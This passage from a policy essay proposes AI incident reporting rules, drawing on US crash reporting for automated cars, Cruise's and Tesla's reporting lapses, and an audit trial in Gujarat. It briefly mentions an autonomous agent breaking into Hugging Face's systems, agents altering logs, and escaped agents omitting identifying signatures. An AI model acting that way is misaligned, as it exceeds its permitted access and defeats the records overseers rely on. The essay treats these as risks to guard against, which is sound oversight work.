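US road safety already has a large reporting system that depends on recorded facts. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered carmakers and self-driving companies to report crashes in which the automation was switched on, whatever caused them. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver must stay attentive.

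### Definitions that leave out blame

A crash is reportable if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Suppose a driver takes back the wheel 12 seconds before hitting a barrier. The manufacturer may be right that the driver caused the crash, but it still has to report the crash if the outcome was serious enough.

"Engaged" also includes an attempt to switch the system on, even if the car rejected it. Without that clause, if a driver pressed the button, wrongly believed that the car had taken over and drifted into a lorry, the manufacturer could truthfully say that its system was off. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a reply to public comments, explains that the 30 seconds allow for the handover between car and driver, and for confusion about which of them is driving. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting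 ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) lists a revised definition of "engaged" among the main changes in that year's version of the order.

A "crash" is any physical impact with another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. The automated car doesn't have to hit anything itself. When it brakes suddenly and a van behind it swerves into a tree, the crash counts if the car contributed to the impact or somebody alleges that it did. This is the only part of the order that involves cause, and because an allegation is enough, the manufacturer can't avoid reporting by denying that its car contributed.

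A company must report a serious crash within five calendar days of having "notice" of it. It has notice when information about a crash reaches it from any source and in any form, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Investigating the crash doesn't pause the deadline, whereas a developer might argue that an investigation does so under California's SB 53. NHTSA rejected suggestions that reports should be verified first, because it wants them while the evidence is fresh.

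The rest of the trigger is a set of outcomes that outsiders can usually check. A five-day report is due if anyone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or if an air bag inflates. For automated driving systems, it is also due if any vehicle has to be towed. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car struck something rather than being struck.

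According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the agency's older early-warning rules required manufacturers to report a death only if somebody was already claiming that the vehicle was defective. The reports arrived quarterly and did not identify which vehicles had automation. A regulator looking for a fault in automated driving therefore had to wait until a bereaved family or their lawyer alleged one.

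Similar definitions would work for the triage software. "Engaged" would cover a nurse who opened the ranking and dismissed it, and "notice" would cover a complaint from the patient's daughter even before the hospital had looked into it. The hospital could still believe that the nurse was entirely to blame, but it would have to state that belief in a report.

### What still goes wrong

Taking cause out of the reporting trigger doesn't make the data easy to interpret. According to NHTSA's guide to its crash data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, some companies classed Level 2 assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. This mistake matters because the two categories imply different answers about who should have been watching the road. A form can avoid it by asking for the product's name and version, which the company knows, and leaving the regulator to look up the legal category.

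Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. Some cars send detailed data to the manufacturer almost immediately. Others send little or nothing, so the manufacturer depends on owners, who may not mention that the automation was on. With illustrative numbers, suppose that maker A's cars have 1,000 reportable crashes and it learns of 90%, while maker B's have 1,500 and it learns of 20%:

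$$1{,}000 \times 0.9 = 900 \qquad 1{,}500 \times 0.2 = 300$$

Maker B has half as many crashes again, but anyone comparing the reports would think its cars were three times safer.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second, in Philadelphia, when investigators contacted it a month later. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to send crash data. Consumer Reports proposes that any manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles be required to identify and report incidents. That seems right, because a reporting duty triggered by a fact is useful only if somebody records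 that fact, and without this requirement the order rewards companies for choosing not to know about crashes.

The data also can't be used to calculate crash rates, because companies don't have to state how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles. Electrek believes that Tesla's systems also cover more miles than any other carmaker's, so Tesla's large share of the reports is weak evidence of how dangerous they are. NHTSA has declined to collect mileage because it uses the reports to decide what to investigate, and can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation.

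That answer makes sense for an agency that only wants early warnings, but NHTSA also publishes the counts, and readers will compare companies whatever the guide advises. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry, complains that the data are of limited use because nobody has adjusted them for the number of vehicles or miles driven, but its recommended changes don't include reporting mileage.

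### The missing narratives

The crash form has a free-text narrative where the company describes what happened. A company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential as business information: this narrative, the version of the automation, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA still receives the full narrative, but the public and outside researchers do not.

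Electrek found that Tesla has withheld the narrative from 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while almost no other carmaker does so. Tesla has also requested confidentiality for material it supplied when NHTSA followed up eight reported incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

In May 2026 Tesla refiled its reports on its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, this time with the narratives public. They covered 17 crashes, and Electrek notes that every report listed the automated driving system as engaged. But the narratives showed that a remote operator had been driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In one, from July 2025, the safety monitor in the car asked for help. The remote operator took over, sped up, drove over the kerb and hit a metal fence.

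Anyone who saw only the public fields would probably have blamed the software for that crash. The entry "engaged" was correct under the order's definition, but it left out the most important fact, which was in text that Tesla had withheld. In this case, secrecy encouraged readers to blame the software too much, to the company's disadvantage. A form should therefore have a separate field, which no company can withhold, for who or what was in control at the moment of impact. The narrative can then hold the remaining details, including any trade secrets.

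Most reports are also never updated. NHTSA expects updates to only 9% of Level 2 reports and 4% of serious automated-driving reports. The order requires a company to update a serious crash report if it receives materially new information on certain points, but it doesn't require the company to look for that information, even if the company wrote "unknown" on day five.

### The 2025 amendment

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) was stricter than the current order in several ways.

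| Matter | 2023 version | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist | Report in one day, update within ten | Report in five days, update only on new information |
| Level 2 crash in which the only trigger is a tow-away | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Always reportable | Reportable above $1,000 of damage, or if the car crashed alone or struck something |
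| Crash that involves several reporting companies | Each reports | One reports, unless another has materially different information |
| Month with nothing to report | A return stating so | No return |

NHTSA gives practical reasons for these changes. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, even though the agency often took several days to follow up and companies usually contacted it directly about the most notable crashes. Several reports on the same crash added little and sometimes confused the agency's staff. NHTSA expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319 under the previous version.

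Critics object from both sides. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports regrets the loss of the Level 2 tow-away reports and argues that the changes do nothing about companies that report too few crashes. The Alliance wants NHTSA to go much further by dropping Level 2 systems from the order, since the driver is supposed to stay in control, and cutting the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with a United Nations vehicle regulation. It notes that about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year were available with a Level 2 system, and argues that a rule covering so many cars should go through the full rule-making process. NHTSA kept the order unchanged after fourteen public comments, but plans to turn it into a regulation.

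The longer deadline seems a sensible trade-off. Nobody can establish the cause of a serious crash in a day, and a rushed first account is more likely to need correcting. The argument about workload is less persuasive. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year at about two hours each, or the work of roughly ten full-time employees across 110 companies. The Alliance replies that companies must also screen crashes that turn out not to be reportable, and that manufacturers sent the agency about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022. If each took an hour to screen, the whole industry would need about ten more people.

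Dropping the second company's report is a bigger loss than NHTSA suggests. A second report is useful in the rare case where the first is false, though most pairs will agree and the second will be redundant. The exception for "materially different information" helps only if the second company knows what the first one wrote and is willing to contradict a business partner. For the triage software, the hospital and the developer should each answer the factual questions without seeing the other's answers, so that the regulator's computer can look for differences.

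The monthly return was also useful because a company that wanted to keep quiet about a crash had to make a false statement.

The five-second window would bring back some of the argument about cause. If a system switches off and the driver crashes eight seconds later, the crash would be left out of the data because the human was nominally driving. A 30-second window would include some crashes unrelated to the automation, but that is tolerable in an order that doesn't assign blame. Recording the number of seconds since the system was last on would let analysts apply whichever window they prefer.

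### "May have caused or contributed"

Under US medical device rules, the duty to report depends on cause. A manufacturer must report when its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. The test is broad because contributing includes user error, and the triage patient's injury would easily meet it if the software counted as a device. But applying the test still takes judgement, and the manufacturer need not report if a medically qualified person could reasonably conclude that the device played no part. The developer of the triage software might therefore ask its own doctor whether the nurse's decision explains the delay. Under a rule like the crash order, the doctor's opinion would not affect whether the developer had to report.

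Whoever fills in a device report also chooses whether to file it as a death, an injury or a malfunction. Lalani and co-authors showed in 2021 that some reports of patient deaths were filed under other categories, where anyone searching for deaths would miss them. A better form would ask whether the patient is alive and let the regulator's computer choose the category. Researchers reported in the BMJ in 2025 that manufacturers had also sent many reports late. A form can make lateness easy to see by asking when the reporter first heard of the event, and from whom, rather than when the reporter concluded that it was reportable.

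### How AI incident templates ask about cause

Templates for AI incidents differ mainly in how early they ask for a cause. Sidhu and colleagues compare several and propose their own. The European Commission's draft template opens with "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", then leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. Giving reporters time to establish the cause is sensible, but the first question assumes that something went wrong with the system. A hospital that blames a nurse can answer "nothing" without lying, and the regulator would not learn how the software ranked the patient.

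The OECD framework and a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a US think tank, both have reporters classify the cause from the outset. The OECD framework's answers overlap, so several of them fit the triage case. Fixed categories are easier to count than free text, but they require the most judgement when the reporter knows least, and a category chosen in the first week may be awkward to withdraw later.

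The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose comes closest to the crash order. In the incident description, reporters state what the system did or failed to do, under the instruction "Avoid causal explanations". Suspected contributing factors come at the end, where reporters can tick as many as apply, including problems with the data or the model, user behaviour, organisational context and "unknown". Reporters must mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown.

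Two details of the form weaken the separation of facts from causes. The reporter has to label each system as the "main contributing system" or another contributing one well before the part on causes, with no option for a system that was running but may have had no effect. The reporter can also mark a date as estimated but has no similar way to show uncertainty about a suspected cause, which is usually far less certain than a date. Sidhu and colleagues note that one existing classification of AI failures labels each cause "known" or "potential".

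The Commission's template asks for an incident's end date without defining it, so one company could give the day it repaired the software and another the day the harm stopped. If a developer fixed the triage software in a week but patients suffered for months, either date would be defensible, but the repair date would make the incident look much shorter.

### A model form

The form below combines the crash order's facts with the later questions about cause. The reporter has to complete its three parts in order. The first part covers only things that the logs and medical records should contain, and the hospital's computer should fill it in where possible. The answers are invented for the triage case, in which the software ranks patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

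| Part 1: recorded facts | The hospital's answer | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI systems were running, and in which version? | Triage ranking software, version 4.2 | Software log |
| What did each system output or do, and when? | Ranked the patient 4 at 14:07 | Software log |
| What did a person do next, and when? | A nurse accepted the ranking at 14:08. A doctor first saw the patient at 17:07 | Software log, medical record |
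| What happened to the person affected? | Heart attack with lasting damage | Cardiologist's report |
| Which changes would have avoided the delay? List each one that would have been enough by itself | A software ranking of 1 or 2, or a decision by the nurse to overrule the 4 | Waiting times of patients ranked 1 and 2 that afternoon |
| When did you first hear of the event, and from whom? | The next morning, from the ward | Staff email |

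The question about changes is the closest the first part gets to cause. The answer should include both the software and the nurse, so the hospital doesn't have to choose between them. A hospital that mentioned only the nurse would leave out an answer that its own waiting times support, and an inspector could show this from the records.

In the second part, the reporter lists every factor that may have contributed, how likely each is to have done so, and the evidence. The reporter gives each likelihood as one of four bands: under 10%, 10–50%, 50–90% or over 90%. A reporter may answer "unknown", but must then say what would settle the question and give a date for an update.

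| Part 2: possible factor | Likelihood that it contributed | Evidence, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The software ranked the patient too low | Over 90% | The log and the later diagnosis |
| The nurse accepted the ranking | Over 90% | The log |
| Staff shortage left too little time to check | 10–50% | Shift records show forty seconds per patient. The nurse is unsure whether more time would have helped |
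| Version 4.2 misreads unusual heart-attack symptoms in general | Unknown, update due in 30 days | The developer has yet to test similar cases |

The form omits a question about the main cause because that would restore the choice between "software fault" and "human error". The last row separates a software fault from a single wrong ranking. The hospital can be sure the software ranked this patient too low without knowing why, and other hospitals need to know whether it will happen again.

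The third part is one question: "Did an AI system contribute to this event?" A named manager has to answer "yes", "no" or "not yet known" and sign the answer. On New York's layoff form, employers could avoid mentioning AI by leaving a box blank. On this form, a manager who wants to deny that the software contributed has to write "no" beneath a log showing that it ranked a heart-attack patient 4 out of 5. Some will still do it, but the false statement will be traceable to them.

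The division into parts also fits the protection proposed earlier for candid reports, which would cover the hospital's assessment in the second part but not the records behind the first. Penalties can follow the same division. A wrong version number is easy to prove and, if the hospital doesn't correct it within a reasonable time, easy to penalise. The hospital should not be penalised for an honest estimate of "10–50%" that later turns out to be too low.

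### Compared with a single checkbox

A form with only a box marked "AI caused this incident" would give other hospitals no useful information, whether or not the box was ticked. The hospital could honestly leave it blank because the nurse had the authority to overrule the ranking, and the regulator would then learn nothing about the software. If the hospital ticked it, the regulator would learn that AI was to blame but not which system was involved, what it did or whether anyone could have stopped it.

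A checkbox also loses information when everyone is honest. Imagine that forty hospitals each have one dangerous delay, and each thinks there is a 40% chance that the software contributed. If they tick the box only when they think AI's involvement is more likely than not, none of them will. The regulator will see a zero, although the hospitals' own estimates imply that the software contributed to about sixteen delays:

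$$40 \times 0.4 = 16$$

Four bands are less precise than exact percentages, but forty answers of "10–50%" would still be a warning. If those boxes were left blank, the reports would look the same as reports of forty delays in which the software played no part.

Dishonest hospitals can make the estimates useless by answering "under 10%" every time. The first part is harder to manipulate because an investigator can still compare versions and rankings across hospitals. To hide a pattern there, hospitals would have to falsify their logs, which is much more serious than choosing the most convenient of several true causes.

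The form takes longer than ticking a box. The first part probably takes about two hours, which is NHTSA's estimate for a crash report, and the second could take days if the hospital investigates properly. That is too long for every corrected ranking, so the short notices proposed for minor events should contain only the first three questions, filled in from the logs.

A hospital that wants to hide the software's part could also abuse the space by listing fifteen possible factors, including unlikely ones such as the lighting, and rating them all "10–50%". The evidence column discourages this, because an inspector can reject any factor listed without evidence. The regulator could also require reporters to put the most likely factors first and limit the list to about six. A determined lawyer will still be able to write six vague entries, but the version number and the ranking will already be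 recorded above them.

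## Checking reports against independent evidence

A reporter can answer even a well-worded form falsely, and most of the records behind the answers are its own. A regulator therefore needs some evidence that the reporter didn't produce, or at least couldn't easily change. The strongest evidence on whether such checks make reports more truthful comes from factories in western India.

### The auditors of Gujarat

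Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit. An outside auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The system has safeguards on paper. Auditors need recertification every two years, may not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and can lose their certificate for an inaccurate report.

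Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Each factory under the new rules got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then visited unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, with those whose readings best matched the re-measurements earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter of auditors earning 35,000.

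Under the old rules, the audits were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but only 41% did when re-measured. Auditors placed 73% of factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19% belonged there. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than it would have cost to take the samples properly, so some auditors probably never took them.

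Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 readings in every 100 as within the limit. The new rules cut that to five or six. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from recruiting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. That fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. The size of the reduction is less certain than the effect on honesty, because a few factories under the old rules had extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

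The trial can't show which part of the package mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of it together. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had a separate effect, but their timing wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory can add a bribe to an auditor's fixed fee if nobody checks the readings, and checks do little if auditors still win business through a reputation for leniency.

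### The same design for AI incidents

For AI incidents, the regulator could keep a list of qualified investigators and draw one at random for each serious event. A levy on developers and deployers would fund the investigators' fixed fee, which would be high enough to cover the work. A second team would re-examine one case in five, and investigators whose findings it confirmed would earn more. If the forty hospitals in the earlier example file 96 full reports a year, the second team would re-examine about 19.

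The regulator should score investigators only on the facts in the form's first part, such as the software version, the ranking and the times. The concentration of particles in a chimney has a single true value, but the triage delay has several true causes. If investigators were paid more for agreeing with the second team about the cause, they would learn to give the most conventional answer.

The second change concerns re-measurement. An engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later, but an AI developer may have replaced its software by then. The developer would have to keep version 4.2 working, along with the data used to rank the patient, so that the second team could run it again. A language model may also give a different answer each time, so the team would have to repeat the case, perhaps a hundred times, and report how often the fault recurred.

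Random assignment also needs enough investigators. If there were only three, a developer could stay on good terms with all of them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. Far fewer organisations can examine an advanced AI model, and some of them rely on developers for access or income.

### Errors that need no liar

Sometimes the reporting form causes the error. US oil and gas companies have mostly calculated their methane emissions by formula, multiplying the number of valves, tanks and other parts by a standard rate for each. In 2024 Evan Sherwin and co-authors published nearly a million aircraft measurements of oil and gas sites in six US regions. On average, about 3% of the gas produced was escaping, roughly three times the share implied by the government's national inventory. Fewer than 2% of well sites accounted for at least half of well-site emissions. Later that year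 the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, published results from its own flights over a larger area, which put emissions at more than four times the government's estimate.

Suppose a company has 1,000 sites and the formula assigns one kilogram an hour to each, so it reports 1,000 kilograms an hour. If ten of the sites each leak an extra 200 kilograms an hour through a tank hatch stuck open, the true figure is 3,000, three times what the company reported by following the instructions. In 2024 the EPA added a category to the form for large releases, including some that outside observers detect. In September 2025 it proposed suspending the oil and gas reports until 2034.

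A hospital could make the same mistake by multiplying its number of patients by the error rate the developer found in testing. With 10,000 patients a month and an error rate of 0.2%, it would report 20 wrong rankings every month, even when a bad update caused 200. A reviewer could serve the same purpose as the aircraft by taking a sample of medical records and comparing each ranking with the final diagnosis.

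The methane results are also a reason not to rely on a small random sample. If one hospital in forty has a severe fault, a random check of eight hospitals will miss it four times in five. A basic automatic scan of every hospital's logs, followed by a close look at the most unusual logs, would be more likely to find it.

Statistical tests can reveal suspicious figures without any new measurements. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton tested companies' reports to the US Toxics Release Inventory. They first compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors, and found that the monitors did not always show the large falls that companies had reported. They then looked at first digits. In many collections of figures that range from very small to very large, the share beginning with the digit *d* is close to

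$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who guess or invent numbers seldom reproduce this pattern, which is called Benford's law. The reported releases of lead and nitric acid departed from it.

A departure from the expected pattern doesn't identify which sites misreported, and honest rounding can also cause one. For AI incidents, the test might suit financial losses or numbers of affected users, which vary enormously, but it would be no use for urgency rankings from 1 to 5. The comparison with monitors is more convincing because it uses evidence that companies did not write.

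### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging.

The reports could truthfully describe a crash that a human driver had started. But they left out the dragging, the part for which the taxi's software was most clearly responsible. That omission was under-attribution, even if every sentence in the reports was accurate.

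California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another agency and then obtained the full video. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. According to Teslarati's *Cruise ordered to pay $1.5 million over crash response*, Cruise paid the $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and accepted stricter reporting requirements for at least two years. The state's utilities commission imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

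The three sums come to about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits stopped the company's driverless service in California and probably cost it far more. A regulator that can suspend a permit may therefore have a much stronger deterrent than its maximum fine.

Cruise's omission was discovered because the taxi had recorded the dragging and more than one agency was asking about the crash. But Cruise held the recording, and an official who had seen only the first part would have had little reason to ask for the rest. A reporting rule should require the whole recording, from a fixed time before the event until the system is switched off.

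### Tesla's late reports

The crash order gives companies a few days to report a serious crash. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an "audit query", its standard check on legal compliance, because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla had sent many of the reports in a single batch. It blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

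NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that October, lists more than a hundred late reports. The agency asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash, which data outages since 2021 might have affected its reports, and whether communication equipment in the cars had failed. It also asked what Tesla does when a customer's complaint or a lawsuit alleges a crash that the company's own data don't confirm. Citing a newspaper article, the agency asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. Tesla had blamed a drunk driver. That might be correct, but Tesla would still have had to report the crash if the driver assistance had been on.

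Tesla had until 21 November 2025 to answer. CBT News later reported that Tesla cited the inquiry, along with other open federal probes, when it asked for more time in another case. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty since, so it remains unclear whether the delays were due to a technical fault, neglect or a choice.

NHTSA could spot the late reports by comparing the date of each crash with the date of its report. This check takes little effort and doesn't require judging the cause. But it can't reveal a crash that nobody reported, so the agency needed the newspaper for that.

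The missing crashes may also be the most severe. In a letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators point out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the automatic system receives nothing. An authority that relied on such a system would learn about minor crashes more reliably than fatal ones.

Tesla withholds its crash narratives, but the public can still see the city, month, vehicle, road type, speed and time of each crash. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) explains how journalists at the news site Electrek try to fill the gaps by comparing these details with local news reports of fatal crashes. They convert the time in each federal report to local time and compare it with the time the police gave. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*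 (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further matches. A match shows that the system was reported as engaged, but does not show whether it caused the death.

Independent evidence can also show that the software was not at fault. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told sheriff's deputies that an automated driving system was in use, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot. A driver who has killed somebody has a reason to blame the car, and a regulator that believed only accounts unfavourable to the company would have recorded the wrong cause.

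Investigations this thorough are rare. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Tesla has reported nearly 4,000 such crashes since 2021, or about 80 for every special investigation. By contrast, the engineers in Gujarat re-measured one reading in five.

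### Evidence that AI companies don't fully control

Checking a report starts with **preserved logs**, because other evidence is hard to interpret without them. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, will require companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short for many incidents, because the average reporting delay in the news-based database discussed earlier was 170 days, or almost six months. A better rule would require companies to keep logs for as long as an injured person can sue, and forbid them to delete logs once anyone has reported or alleged an incident.

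The organisation that keeps the logs can alter them, and so can an AI agent with access to them. As a partial defence, the hospital's computer can send the regulator a short code each day, calculated from that day's logs. If anyone later changes an entry, the logs will no longer produce the same code. The regulator doesn't need to see any patient's data. However, the code can't prove that the entries were true when the computer wrote them.

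The law should also specify a format. In a separate Tesla investigation, NHTSA (2026) extended a deadline to 9 March after the company said that it had to convert crash logs and videos into readable files.

**Agent identifiers** connect an action to the AI agent that took it. They matter most when an agent acts on somebody else's computers, because the victim may see only an unfamiliar account or network address. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were involved (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends more reliable identification of agents and rules on which data developers must preserve.

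An agent could attach a digitally signed code to each request it sends, while its developer keeps a register of the model version, instructions and user behind each code. The signature makes a code hard to forge, but an agent that has escaped its controls can leave it off, and so can a criminal who runs a freely available model. A missing code therefore does not show who acted. Network and cloud companies' records are a useful second source because neither the agent nor its developer can easily edit them, unless the developer also owns the cloud service.

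**Deployers and victims** can contradict a developer's account. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent AI incidents from breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators as well as from developers. But a developer can put a confidentiality clause in a hospital's contract or a patient's settlement, so the law should void any such clause that would stop someone from talking to the regulator. Victims can also help only if they know that AI was involved, and some will blame it wrongly, as the driver in Texas may have done.

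**Whistleblowers** may be the only source of evidence about what a company knew when it filed its report. California's SB 53 protects employees of advanced AI developers whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Those provisions would not cover an engineer at the triage company or most of the hospital's employees. A company can also restrict an investigation to a few people, which limits what whistleblowers learn and could let the company identify anyone who leaked the findings. An internal channel is therefore a poor substitute for a direct channel to the regulator.

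**Independent investigators** can test all the other evidence, but only if they have access to it. GovAI says that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents, including the evaluator METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. If the developer decides what investigators see, it can steer them away from the most damaging evidence without falsifying anything. The law should therefore settle their access before any incident occurs. They would need the complete logs, the exact model version, interviews with staff, and the right to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

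Investigators also need a way to deal with evasive answers. In a dispute over the safety certification of a Tesla robotaxi, NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) requires a responsible officer to swear that the company has searched its documents diligently and answered completely. Falsifying or withholding information can lead to up to 15 years in prison, a penalty that, unlike a fine on the company, falls on an individual. The government can still weaken the investigators by cutting their budget or replacing their leaders, so it helps if victims and journalists can ask questions too.

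### Estimating the missing reports

A regulator with two separate lists of incidents can use the number that appear on both to estimate how many appear on neither. Biologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose companies report 60 incidents in a year. An outside source, such as a team that searches court records and news stories, finds 40. Twelve incidents are on both lists. The companies therefore reported 12 of the 40 incidents that the outsiders found, or 30%. If that share holds for all incidents, the 60 reports are 30% of the total:

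$$N = \frac{60 \times 40}{12} = 200$$

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 matches. Allowing for chance alone, the companies' true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%, which would put the total between about 130 and 330. Even a rate of 45% is low enough to reject a claim that companies report nearly everything.

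The larger uncertainty comes from the assumption that the lists are independent, meaning that outsiders are equally likely to find an incident whether or not a company has reported it. In practice, severe incidents are more likely to reach both lists. Imagine that there were really 400 incidents, 50 severe and 350 minor, and that the lists break down like this:

| | Real total | Companies report | Outsiders find | On both lists | Estimate |
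|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Minor | 350 | 35 | 20 | 2 | 350 |
| All together | 400 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |

The bottom row has the same 60, 40 and 12 as before, but the estimate is half the real total. Companies reported 15% of incidents, not the 30% that the method suggests. When the same incidents tend to reach both lists, the method overstates the share that companies report. Calculating severe and minor incidents separately corrects the estimate here, although two matches are far too few to rely on in practice.

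The estimate can also be too high. If patients mostly contact journalists after a hospital has refused to report, most incidents on the outside list will be missing from the official one. With six matches instead of 12, the estimate would be 400 even if the real total were 200. A regulator can test for both errors by adding a third list, such as insurance claims, and checking whether each pair of lists gives a similar estimate.

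The lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident. If eight of the outsiders' 40 turned out not to involve AI, and none of those were among the matches, the estimate would fall to 160. If the investigators missed three of the 12 matches because companies had withheld the details, the estimate would rise to 60 × 40 / 9, or about 267. Withholding narratives, as Tesla does, can therefore make a company appear to report a smaller share of its incidents than it does. Giving every incident a public reference number, with its date and location, would prevent most of these errors.

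The matched incidents can also be used to compare the causes companies reported with the causes found in outside evidence. If the outside evidence shows that AI contributed to all 12 incidents and the companies left it out of three reports, a quarter of the matched reports understate its role. Companies may be more careful about incidents that are already in the news, so the share among the other 48 reports could be higher.

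### Warning signs in the data

Most regulators won't have a good second list at first, but they can look for odd patterns in the reports they receive. Such a pattern is a reason to inspect one hospital rather than another, though it doesn't prove that anyone lied.

Long runs of zeros are the easiest to find. The forty hospitals file an average of 2.4 full reports a year each. If incidents occur at random and the hospitals are alike, the chance that an honest hospital has nothing to report for *t* years is

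$$e^{-2.4t}$$

A hospital has about a 9% chance of an empty year by luck, so three or four of the forty hospitals would have one. The chance of three empty years in a row is less than 0.1%. An inspector should ignore the first empty year and visit after the third, allowing for hospitals that have fewer patients or rarely use the software.

The clearest sign of false reporting in Gujarat was a cluster of readings just below the threshold. If a report is due when a patient waits more than three hours, a regulator should count the waits of between two hours fifty minutes and three hours. A cluster there may be innocent, since staff who know about the limit might hurry to see patients before three hours have passed. The regulator should be able to tell the difference from the logs, because a patient whom a doctor really saw at two hours fifty will have test orders and prescriptions from soon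 afterwards.

A stated cause that changes after a lawsuit also deserves attention. Litigation can uncover new evidence, and honest reporters should be free to correct themselves, but honest corrections should go in both directions. If ten hospitals revise their reports after patients sue, and all ten change "software fault" to "human error", the chance of all ten changing that way would be about one in a thousand if each direction were equally likely. The regulator can see this pattern only if it keeps every dated version of a report and requires the reporter to name the new evidence behind each change.

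When an organisation submits reports in batches, as Tesla did, it has usually just found a gap in its own system. The regulator should ask which other incidents the gap affected before it raises penalties, because raising them could discourage the company from looking further.

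## One incident under current rules and under a redesigned mandate

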